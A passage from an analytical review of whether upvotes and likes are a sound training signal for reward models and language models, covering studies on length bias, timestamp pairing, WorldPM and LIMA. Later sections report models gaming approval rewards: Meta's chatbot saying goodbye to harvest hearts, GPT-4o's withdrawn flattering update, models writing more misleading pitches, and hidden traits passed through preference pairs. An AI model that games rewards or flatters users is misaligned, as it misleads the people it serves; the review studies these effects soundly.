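The evidence is strongest that communities reward confidence over hedging. Definitive replies won more often on subjective questions, and posts with more hedging did slightly worse. But the studies measured writing style, not whether the confident replies were right, so we can only infer that voters reward more confidence than the writer's knowledge justifies. Such a bias would matter most in subjects like law and medicine.

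The evidence that voters prefer wit to care is much weaker. Jokes had a small positive association with winning, and informal language a larger one, but nothing shows that voters preferred them to kindness or caution. Cautionary advice made no difference in the reply pairs, and replies that asked no follow-up questions did 9 points worse. In the advice communities in *VASTU*, supportive and polite language was the best predictor of a high score. Readers seem to reward entertainment in some communities and care in others.

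The claim that communities reward consensus over dissent is mostly inferred from how votes are counted. *The Language of Approval* found a small advantage for posts containing words of agreement such as "OK", with an odds ratio of 1.02. An earlier study listed dissent among the values found in highly upvoted comments, but dissent wasn't a significant predictor in *The Language of Approval*. Neither result shows what happens when someone disagrees with most of a community. Reddit users' preference for critical replies doesn't show this either, because a reply that calls a poster's plan foolish may express what everyone else in the thread thinks.

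A direct test would compare equally good answers for and against each community's majority opinion on a subject. Political subreddits would be the obvious place to start. *VASTU*'s models performed best on them, with an AUROC of 0.76. The paper suggests this may be because well-reasoned, civil comments have consistent language. It could equally be because some of these communities have a political position that a model can learn to recognise.

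The values members say they hold only partly match how they vote. *The Language of Approval* describes two earlier surveys, in which Reddit users most often named the quality of the content and 46% of moderators mentioned kind or civil behaviour. The penalty for toxic posts and the reward for clear ones fit those answers, but civility doesn't seem to bring comments higher scores. Community rules are also a poor guide to what votes reward. In the five subreddits whose rules the researchers read, hardly any rules explained how to write a good post, and most covered what members may not do or how to format a title.

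### When a norm carries expertise

Some local norms are prejudices to remove, but others are a community's way of recognising good work, and an outside judge may be worse at it. Members of r/AskHistorians expect rigorous answers in a neutral tone, whereas members of r/2007scape, a board about an online game, enjoy humour and jargon. Anyone who applied a single standard of quality to both would misjudge one or the other.

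Some comments that GPT-4o wrongly predicted would do well sounded authoritative but were factually wrong, or lacked the nuance that expert communities such as r/AskHistorians require. In those cases, a confident tone influenced the community's voters less than it influenced the model. The researchers looked at only ten mistakes from each community, too few to show how common such cases are. The examples fit the earlier expert study, in which historians often agreed with the votes.

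As in that study, moderation probably explains part of the result. It also limits what a model can learn from the votes, because datasets such as *VASTU* leave out removed comments. A preference pair from r/AskHistorians therefore compares two acceptable answers, and the reward model is never trained on the unsourced or joking replies that the community rejects most firmly. To learn the norm against such replies, it would need the removed answers as well as the votes.

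## Do reward models trained on votes learn the distortions?

A reward model receives only text, so a distortion in the votes can bias it only if the distortion correlates with something in the wording. Researchers can test for this by training the same model on raw votes and on corrected votes, then comparing the results.

### An experiment with short stories

The most direct test comes from Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*. They used r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where one person posts an idea and others reply with short stories. They left out stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, along with very short and very long ones. They then paired stories that answered the same prompt and applied three filters:

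1. The gap in scores had to be at least 25% of the winner's score.
2. The winner had to be the later of the two stories, so it couldn't owe its higher score to having been on the page longer. This is timestamp pairing.
3. Longer stories had to win no more often than shorter ones. After the first two filters, the longer story won 65% of pairs. The researchers grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some until the two sides were even.

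This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. The researchers trained a small, one-billion-parameter reward model on each of three versions of the training data and tested all three models on the same filtered test set.

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap and 10-upvote minimum, no timestamp pairing | 395,000 | Levels off at 65% |
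| Score gap and timestamp pairing, no length balancing | 1.03 million | Levels off at 70% |
| All filters | 43,827 | Above 70% |

A larger model, with eight billion parameters, reached 78% with all the filters.

The model trained on the unfiltered pairs had nine times as much data as the one trained on the filtered pairs, but it did worse. Its accuracy had levelled off, so more unfiltered pairs would have helped little. It wasn't simply too small, because a model of the same size did better with the filtered pairs. If the errors in the unfiltered votes had been random, the extra data should have largely made up for them.

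However, the second set also appears to include stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, which would explain why it is much bigger than the first despite the extra filter. The five-point gain therefore combines the effects of timestamp pairing, more data and probably noisier scores. The last step also combines two changes, because it restores the minimum score and balances the lengths.

A more serious problem is that the test pairs passed the same filters as the best training set. The later story wins every test pair, so any sign in the text that a story came later helps a model pick the winner. Later stories might be more polished or avoid a plot twist that someone had already used. A model trained on timestamp-paired data can learn such signs and score higher on this test, even if readers don't care about them. The five points may therefore come partly from better predictions of what readers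 like and partly from better guesses about which story came later.

The length result is easier to interpret. Always picking the longer story would be right 65% of the time before balancing and 50% after it. The model trained without length balancing strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Suppose it was right on 90% of the pairs that the longer story won and 50% of the others. It would score 70% on the balanced test, but on an unbalanced one it would score

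$$0.65 \times 90\% + 0.35 \times 50\% = 76\%.$$

A curator who tests a reward model on ordinary vote pairs will therefore mistake some of its length bias for skill.

Timestamp pairing may even have added to the length bias. Longer stories take longer to write, so they tend to appear later, and the filter keeps only pairs in which the later story won. Fein and colleagues don't report how often the longer story won before filtering, so this is unconfirmed.

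### Do the story models work elsewhere?

Fein and colleagues ran a small independent test with people who had never seen the votes. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their eight-billion-parameter reward model to select the best and worst story for each prompt. When 46 paid readers compared these pairs, they preferred the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

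This is a modest result for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. With 10 to 13 readers per pair, there were probably about 450 choices, so chance alone could move the figure by four or five points. But readers also disagree about stories, as players of the image game described earlier did about pictures. In a preprint of the same paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) add that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge, predicted the readers' choices no better than chance.

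The reward model did worse on five outside benchmarks of writing quality. It was right on 67% of pairs in one and on 47% to 54% in the other four, where guessing would give 50%. These scores show that what it learned from r/WritingPrompts is a poor guide to writing quality in general. They don't show that it misjudges Reddit stories, because the benchmarks mostly compare edited drafts of machine-written text.

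Fein and colleagues also used Movva and colleagues' method to find plain-language features of the stories in their pairs. A simple model using those features predicted 61.2% of the winners. Stories that dwelt on the main character's thoughts or had witty or dark dialogue tended to win, while those with long passages about the invented world were less likely to. The researchers take this as evidence that the votes reflect writing quality and not just artefacts of popularity. But the method uses only the text, so it can't directly detect the effects of posting time or an author's reputation. If established authors wrote wittier dialogue and also got extra votes for their names, witty dialogue would be associated with winning even if readers didn't vote for the wit itself.

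Other researchers already use models trained on such votes as judges. In the training example that Ling and colleagues give for their creativity judge, the task is to pick which of two stories would get more upvotes on Reddit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for Reddit stories as its "gold" judge, and the judge's verdicts become the training labels for other reward models. The paper acknowledges that its procedure doesn't eliminate the judge's bias. A reward model that copies the bias therefore scores higher than one that avoids it.

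Li and colleagues' work has a milder version of the problem. Because LitBench supplied pairs for both their training and their tests, a model can also raise its LitBench score by using clues to which story came later. Their other six tests are a better guide to whether the training helped.

### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

Wang and colleagues took few of these precautions and still got good results. For *WorldPM*, they randomly picked two answers with different scores from each thread to form a pair. They counted the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote, which matters much less for a popular answer than the extra point in Anthropic's conversion. They mention no control for posting time, page position or the author's reputation when describing how they built the pairs.

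They first compared forums by training a separate seven-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, and another on a set from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each model got right, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Mathematics board only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM, a public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
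| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

PPE-Human consists of chatbot users' choices between two answers, and PPE-Objective tests whether a model prefers correct answers in subjects such as maths and coding. The other three cover a mix of chat, reasoning and safety.

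The reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes beat those trained on the other two forums on all five benchmarks. It came close to an established reward model and beat it on two of them. A model trained only on votes from the mathematics board did about as well as one trained on the whole network, though most of the test questions were not about mathematics. What the model learned from votes on proofs and calculations seems to apply to answers in general.

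The forums also differ in what people ask, how they write and which answers moderators remove, so these results don't show that Stack Exchange members vote more carefully. Another experiment suggests that at least part of Quora's weakness came from its labels. Wang and colleagues removed the pairs that another reward model ranked differently from the votes and trained on the rest. Quora's score rose from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench and from 60.9% to 74.4% on RM-Bench. The same filter raised Stack Exchange's scores by only about half a point and one point, respectively. The filtered Quora text was good enough to match Stack Exchange, though part of the improvement must come from using the other reward model to choose the pairs.

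Wang and colleagues also trained models only on Stack Exchange pairs in which the votes contradicted the other reward model. These models scored between 16% and 38%, far worse than guessing. They conclude that the disputed votes express genuine preferences and shouldn't count as noise, but the experiment can't establish that. Because only disagreements were selected, every label is the opposite of the other reward model's choice, so training on them would teach the opposite preference even if people had voted at random.

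### What improved with scale

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the full 15 million pairs. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on outside tests as training went on. The results depended on what the test measured:

- **Adversarial tests** pair a sound answer with one that reads well but is off topic, incomplete or contains a planted error. All three models kept improving.
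- **Objective tests** have a correct answer, as in mathematics, coding and factual questions. The smallest model improved on none of them. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all of them.
- **Subjective tests** measure agreement with the preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. More data brought no steady improvement at any size, and the loss sometimes rose.

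Where the models improved, the loss roughly followed a power law,

$$L(N) \approx c\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Each doubling of the data then cuts the loss by the same proportion. For the largest model, this continued across millions of pairs with no correction for exposure.

The adversarial results are the best evidence in favour of votes. A model that had learned only to reward fluent, confident writing would do worse on these tests as it got better at recognising such writing, because the flawed answers are often well written. Stack Exchange voters evidently give low scores to enough well-written but flawed answers for a model to learn to detect them.

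Training on votes first also improved the results of later training on more careful data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. The model picked the better answer in 78.9% of pairs on OffsetBias, one of the adversarial tests, and in 86.6% when it had first been trained on forum votes. With 800,000 comparisons instead of 7,000, training on votes first added only about two points. The company also tried vote-trained models in reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter language model, whose score on the company's internal coding test rose from 56.6 to 64.5.

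The lack of progress on subjective tests is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues think that chatbot users and GPT-4 reward long, heavily formatted answers, while the vote-trained models gradually stop doing so. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the results for both groups of judges, and the largest model then beat the middle one on the chatbot users' choices. But length and formatting can't be the whole explanation, because the adjustment made almost no difference on the comparisons by trained annotators, and even with the adjustment, more training data didn't help.

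### Length comes first

Reward models have long been known to favor longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange and found that the longer answer had more upvotes in 59.6% of them. A longer answer may explain more, so this isn't necessarily bias. But the reward model they trained relied heavily on length, with an average correlation of 0.55 between length and reward among eight answers to the same question.

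Balancing the pairs by length brought the correlation down to −0.09, but also cut the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, so about two fifths of its advantage over guessing had apparently come from length. Yet the less accurate reward model produced a better language model. Language models acting as judges preferred its answers 57% of the time to those of a language model trained with the ordinary reward model, even though its answers averaged 148 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other's 257. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, which makes their preference for the shorter ones more convincing.

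Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model, which had been trained on 100,000 votes, with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to 250 tokens long. The language model trained with the formula beat the starting model 59% of the time, and the one trained with the reward model beat it 58% of the time. By this measure, whatever else the reward model had learned from the votes did not improve the answers.

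*WorldPM* traces how this changes with much more data. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second rose steadily. The model seems to have first learned an easy rule that fits most pairs, and then learned the exceptions.

Wang and colleagues compared the model's dependence on length with that of the votes. They used the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, here whether an answer is the longer one and whether it is the preferred one. If the two answers appear in random order and the longer one is preferred in a share $p$ of the pairs, the coefficient is

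$$\phi = 2p - 1.$$

To see what the early accuracies imply, suppose the longer answer won 59.6% of pairs, as in the older Stack Exchange sample. The model would have chosen the longer answer in

$$0.596 \times 0.82 + 0.404 \times 0.43 = 66\%$$

of them. The phi coefficient would be 0.19 for the votes and 0.32 for the model. The measured coefficients show the same pattern. The model's choices followed length more closely than the votes did, and the gap shrank with more data and larger models. When the reward models had to choose the best of 256 answers, the later versions also picked shorter ones.

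This improvement has a limit, because a reward model that predicted every vote correctly would make the same choices as the voters and so have the same phi coefficient. More training can remove the length bias that the model adds, but not any bias in the votes themselves.

### How a small tilt becomes a strong preference

Reward models also exaggerate preferences for features other than length, including when they are trained on data other than votes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on a general collection of preference data. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the reward models' choices with those of people who read the same pairs of answers.

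On average, the people slightly disliked these features. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of readers more than half the time.

The researchers traced some of this to the training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Perhaps the people who used jargon also knew more, so it was a reasonable clue to quality. In the rewritten answers, jargon no longer came with extra knowledge, but the reward models still favoured it.

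Lists are a less clear case. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the tested models chose it 89.5% of the time. People reading the rewritten pairs liked lists about as much as the models did, so a reward model can depart from its training data and still match what readers want.

Part of the exaggeration requires no error in training at all. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of pairs and two answers are otherwise equal. A perfectly calibrated reward model gives the longer one an advantage of

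$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.4,$$

which correctly represents a 60% chance of winning. But a developer who always takes the answer with the higher reward will take the longer one every time. Rejection sampling does just this, so a 60% tendency in the votes can become a 100% tendency in the answers that the language model learns from. Real answers differ in other ways too, which makes the effect smaller, but it grows with the number of candidates.

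### Which distortions does scale remove?

Random errors in the labels average out. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped for reasons unrelated to the text, an answer that would win with probability $p$ wins with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

instead. With a fifth of the labels wrong, an 80% favourite still wins 68% of the time. The order survives, and when two answers are nearly equal, the curator needs about 2.8 times as many pairs to see the difference equally clearly. Fifteen million pairs can absorb that. A stray early upvote from someone who votes more or less at random belongs here, and so does most of the luck in who happened to visit a page.

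More data makes a reward model more likely to learn a voting error that is linked to features of the text, such as the extra votes hasty answers get from greater exposure. Suppose this exposure lets hasty answers win 60% of the time against equally good careful ones. With 100 such pairs, the estimated win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a model might miss the advantage. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is half a point, and the model will learn the advantage almost exactly.

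Posting time probably causes both kinds of error. The plateau at 65% in the short-story experiment suggests that some of the error is systematic, but the test's design makes it uncertain how much. *WorldPM*'s success shows that systematic error doesn't overwhelm the useful signal on Stack Exchange, but some may still be present. It would help to train a second model at the same scale on timestamp-paired answers, then test both models with judges who haven't seen the votes. Reputation bias may be similar, but neither experiment tested it.

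More votes also can't teach a model a judgement that the voters never made. Most voters don't notice when working code is insecure, so another million votes would only help the model predict more precisely how popular such code is.

The same is true of taste. If Stack Exchange members like a terse correction and chatbot users like a friendly explanation, each additional pair makes the reward model better at predicting what Stack Exchange members like. This would produce the results Wang and colleagues found, with steady progress on questions that have a right answer and none on matters of preference.

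## What happens to models trained to write like popular text?

Popularity can also affect what a language model writes if a developer trains the model to imitate popular text or rewards it for winning approval. There is less evidence about these effects than about reward models, and much of it comes from likes, emoji reactions and simulated readers instead of forum votes.

### Imitating top-voted answers

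Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from r/WritingPrompts. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose the Stack Exchange answers as follows:

1. They sorted the network's sites into 75 on science and technology and 99 on other subjects, dropping five niche sites. They drew 200 examples from each group and limited the dominance of the largest sites.
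2. Within each site, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone.
3. They took the top answer to each question if its score was at least 10.
4. They discarded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers written in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers.
5. They removed links, images and most formatting, but kept code blocks and lists.

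Votes therefore determined both the questions and the answers. The minimum score of 10 probably excluded few answers, because a site's highest-scoring questions attract many readers and the top answers to those questions usually score far above 10. The length rule probably excluded many more, since 1,200 characters is about 200 words and plenty of good answers are shorter.

Zhou and colleagues selected their Reddit data by hand because Reddit users so often upvote wit. They picked the 150 stories from the most upvoted posts on r/WritingPrompts. They took only questions from r/AskReddit and used them for testing.

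Crowd workers judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a language model learns almost all its knowledge before fine-tuning, which mainly teaches it what style and format to use. If they are right, a few outdated facts among the 400 Stack Exchange answers would do little harm, but a habit most of the answers share could show up in everything the model writes.

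To test their filters, they trained a smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the models' answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale, and the model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher. Training on up to 16 times as much filtered data did not raise the score further.

It is tempting to credit the votes with that half point, but the unfiltered set dropped the vote rules and the style rules together. Let $Q_{vs}$ be the resulting model's grade, where $v$ is 1 if the curator applies the vote rules and $s$ is 1 if the curator applies the style rules. Then

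$$Q_{11} - Q_{00} = (Q_{10} - Q_{00}) + (Q_{11} - Q_{10}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the vote rules alone, and the second is the effect of adding the style rules. Zhou and colleagues measured only the total. The vote rules could have contributed all of it or none of it, or could even have done slight harm that the style rules offset.

Length is a plausible alternative explanation. The filtered set contained no short answers, and language models acting as judges tend to favour long ones. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, a reward for length alone worked about as well as a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on a refined version of the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written answers, outperformed models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples. The refinement may have helped as well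 as the length, but the selection did not use votes.

### Training on pairs of forum answers

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a model to help people write supportive replies on r/SuicideWatch, a subreddit where people in crisis seek help from their peers. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose chatbot, and trained it to imitate 42,503 comments. They used up to three of the top comments on each post, all with a score of at least 2.

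They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. They paired comments from the same thread whose scores differed by at least 15, taking the preferred comment from the top 2% by score and the rejected one from the bottom 15%. In some extra pairs, the preferred answer was a top human comment and the rejected one was the model's own reply.

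Paid raters scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Original Reddit comments | Vote-trained model | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.36 | 4.27 |
| Connection with the poster | 2.69 | 3.98 | 3.87 |
| Practical guidance | 2.28 | 4.04 | 4.39 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.47 | 4.52 |

The vote-trained model easily beat the original comments, but so did GPT-5-nano, which had no such training. The raters didn't see replies from the original Mistral model or from a version trained on randomly chosen comments, so the votes may have added little. The model also didn't write much like the community. Its replies averaged 0.98 on a formality scale from 0 to 1, while the Reddit comments averaged 0.53. Kim and colleagues also warn that upvotes may reflect what feels good to bystanders, which may not help the person in distress.

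Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared a model before and after training on votes. They first trained Llama-7B to imitate Stack Exchange answers, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the site's votes. On a measure of word overlap with reference answers from the site, the original model scored 0.194, compared with 0.193 after imitation and 0.179 after reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model for pleasing voters therefore moved its wording slightly further from the site's answers. This doesn't show that its answers got worse, because a good answer can use different words and nobody judged their quality directly.

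### What popular tweets did to a model

The clearest experiment on popularity itself comes from *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, in which Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on tweets selected by popularity, length or content. To isolate popularity, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on tweets with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, and another on tweets with none. They then briefly trained both copies in the same way to follow instructions.

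| Test | No tweets | Tweets with no engagement | Tweets with over 500 engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on science reasoning questions | 77.2 | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Finding and combining information in long texts | 93.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| Risk on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 64.8 | 71.2 |

Training on any tweets made the model worse, but popular tweets did much more damage. Unpopular tweets lowered its score on the reasoning test by 6.5 points, while popular tweets lowered it by 23.1. Tweet length affected reasoning less than popularity did, but it affected safety more. A model trained on short tweets had a risk score of 89.8, compared with 61.2 for one trained on long tweets.

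On the reasoning test, the models mostly failed by answering without reasoning first. Among models trained on tweets that were both short and popular, 84% of failures involved no reasoning at all. Tweets rarely show the steps behind a conclusion, so a model that imitates them may learn to leave the steps out. Even after further training on 50,000 ordinary instructions, the model's reasoning score was still about 17 points below its original level.

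These results are a reason for caution about training on popular text, but they are weak evidence about upvoted forum answers. Engagement differs from approval because the total includes replies and quotes that attack the tweet, and there are no downvotes to subtract. Engagement also depends heavily on how many followers the author has. The experiment compared roughly the top 3% of tweets with tweets that got no reactions, and it tested popularity by itself on only one model.

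The training also differed, because in continued pre-training the model learns to predict the next word of raw posts, with no question to answer. A tweet can become popular without explaining anything, whereas a Stack Exchange answer usually has to solve someone's problem. In the same experiment with Stack Exchange answers, training on the popular ones could easily work better, especially since *WorldPM*'s reward models learned from the site's votes to detect flawed answers.

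### Rewarding models for approval

Other teams have rewarded language models directly for winning approval, but none of the four cases below used forum votes. Likes on Weibo, a Chinese social network, are the closest substitute because strangers give them to public comments and everyone can see the total.

Yu, Li and Xu (2024), in *PopALM*, used Weibo likes to train a model to write popular replies to news posts. They trained a reward model on pairs of comments with different numbers of likes, then used it in reinforcement learning. Raters scored replies to 100 posts on a five-point scale:

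| Model | Informativeness | Specific viewpoint | Likely popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.12 | 1.70 | 1.75 |
| After imitating popular replies | 1.65 | 2.92 | 2.11 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.73 | 2.89 | 2.26 |
| After PopALM's version | 1.91 | 3.14 | 2.89 |

PopALM's replies were more opinionated and less informative than the original model's. When a post described a volunteer who had leaked exam questions, the original model summarised the news, while PopALM wrote, in translation, "Volunteers need training. Fair exams should be a guarantee!" The goal was to predict what the public would like, so this result was intended, but the reply would be useless as a chatbot's answer to a question about the leak. Most of the change in style came from imitation, and reinforcement learning restored some of the lost information.

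Yu and colleagues acknowledge that likes also depend on posting time and the author. To address this, they generate several replies to each post, keep the highest-reward third, and train on the best of those first. This can reduce the effect of random errors, but if famous authors get extra likes and tend to write slogans, the filter will still keep slogans.

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared pairs of sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience chose. In the runs below, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the models' messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

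| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six runs. But each test used about 1,000 products, candidates or news stories, so the increases for sales amount to only three or four messages. Only the increase in Qwen's social media posts is far too large to be luck. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require dishonesty. The abstract's figures are more alarming, partly because it reports relative increases. For sales and elections, it also pairs the audience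 gain from one training run with the misconduct from another.

The simulated audience was a reasonable guide to real people's choices in the one case El and Zou checked. In 925 comparisons, people chose the trained Llama's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict when users of its chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Meta combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

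| Measure | No reward for hearts | Moderate reward | Strong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users put hearts on only about one reply in 1,000, so for every 100,000 replies, the version with the strong reward received about 28 more hearts and said "bye" about 2,100 more times. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because users often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model learned to end conversations, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The team had designed the reward for hearts to depend little on length, and replies stayed about as long as before, but this didn't stop the model from using goodbyes as a shortcut to the reward.

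In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery.

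Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company finished the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI published no figures that separate the effect of the ratings from the other changes, so this is weaker evidence than Meta's trial. But it does show the danger of using approval both to train a model and to decide whether to release it, since users who enjoy flattery will approve of the flattering version.

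Chatbot users normally see one reply with no score beside it, so their ratings are free of herding and position bias. The ratings still rewarded the wrong things, including flattery. So even if a curator removed every effect of exposure and early votes from forum scores, approval might still be a poor goal. But flattery may be less of a problem with forum votes, because most voters are bystanders who have little to gain from a reply that flatters the person who asked. Reddit voters even tended to favour critical replies.

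### Do voters' habits carry over to other subjects?

Meta's goodbyes are an example of a human habit spreading beyond the situation where it made sense, and forum habits could spread the same way. If programmers upvote blunt corrections, a model trained on their votes might also be blunt with someone asking about a bereavement.

It can be hard to tell whether such a habit came from the votes. When a user asked LIMA how to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it replied that it had used Benadryl on dogs before, a claim that makes sense from a forum user but not from a language model. But Zhou and colleagues had removed first-person answers from LIMA's Stack Exchange data, so the model may have learned the habit from forum posts in its pretraining data.

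Opinions are a harder case than style, because it isn't obvious how votes on recipes could teach a model anything about politics. Recent experiments with artificial judges suggest that something like this is possible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that starts with an ordinary set of preference pairs and a language model called the teacher. The researchers write an instruction $s$ that gives the teacher some trait, then measure how much the instruction strengthens its preference for the winning answer in each pair. In essence, the measure is

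$$w = \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x, s)}{p(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the teacher gives to an answer. The researchers select pairs according to this measure. The selected pairs appear to have nothing to do with the trait, but another model that trains on them with DPO acquires it, even if it is a different kind of model from the teacher. The 2026 paper confirmed that the trait became stronger than it did after training on randomly chosen pairs. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can also pass through the scores that a judge model gives.

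These experiments show that preference data can carry a trait that isn't visible in the text, but not that forum votes do. The selection method picks the pairs in which one trait matters most, whereas forum voters have different traits that partly cancel out, and they vote mainly on what an answer says. The risk should be greatest when a forum's voters are very similar and a curator uses millions of their votes. Even then, a shared taste in punctuation or tone seems more likely to carry over to the model than a view on taxes, because every pair contains evidence about style.

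In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), researchers train one model on a judge's choices and another with every label swapped, so that it learns to prefer the rejected answers. This control would also suit a study of real voters. If votes on cooking questions carried political opinions, the two models should move in opposite political directions. If both moved the same way, the cause would more likely be the text or the training itself.

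### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows how much a language model gains from high-scoring forum answers, or how much it loses because the scores are distorted. LitBench compared raw and filtered votes, but only for reward models. To answer both questions, researchers could take several thousand Stack Exchange questions with at least three answers each and build three training sets:

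- **Raw votes:** the highest-scoring answer to each question.
- **Corrected votes:** the answer that ranks highest after an adjustment for exposure, posting time and the author's reputation.
- **Chance:** a randomly chosen answer to each question.

Researchers could fine-tune the same model on equal amounts of text selected at random, by raw votes, and by corrected votes. Comparing the raw-vote model with the random one would show how much selecting by votes improves the model, and comparing the corrected-vote model with the raw-vote one would show how much the distortions reduce that improvement.

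*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) used a similar design to compare simple measures of data quality. It sorted examples by each measure, divided them into low, middle and high groups with roughly equal amounts of text, and fine-tuned a model on each group. The response ratio, which reflects how much of an example is the answer, best predicted which data was useful for training. When the questions are the same, longer answers raise that ratio. The three sets would therefore need answers of similar length as well as the same total amount of text. Otherwise, an effect of length could again be mistaken for an effect of quality.

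Raw and corrected votes will often pick the same answer. If they agree on 80% of questions, only a fifth of the examples will differ between the two training sets, so even a serious distortion may have little visible effect on the model. Repeating the comparison using only the questions on which they disagree would help reveal the effect.

People who haven't seen the scores should judge the resulting models' answers, and separate tests should check whether the facts are right and the code is secure. If one model's answers are better 55% of the time, the researchers would need about 800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They should also train several models on each set, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand answers takes little compute, so the main difficulty is building the second set, which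 requires a credible way to correct the votes.

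## How can a curator correct votes with the data already in hand?

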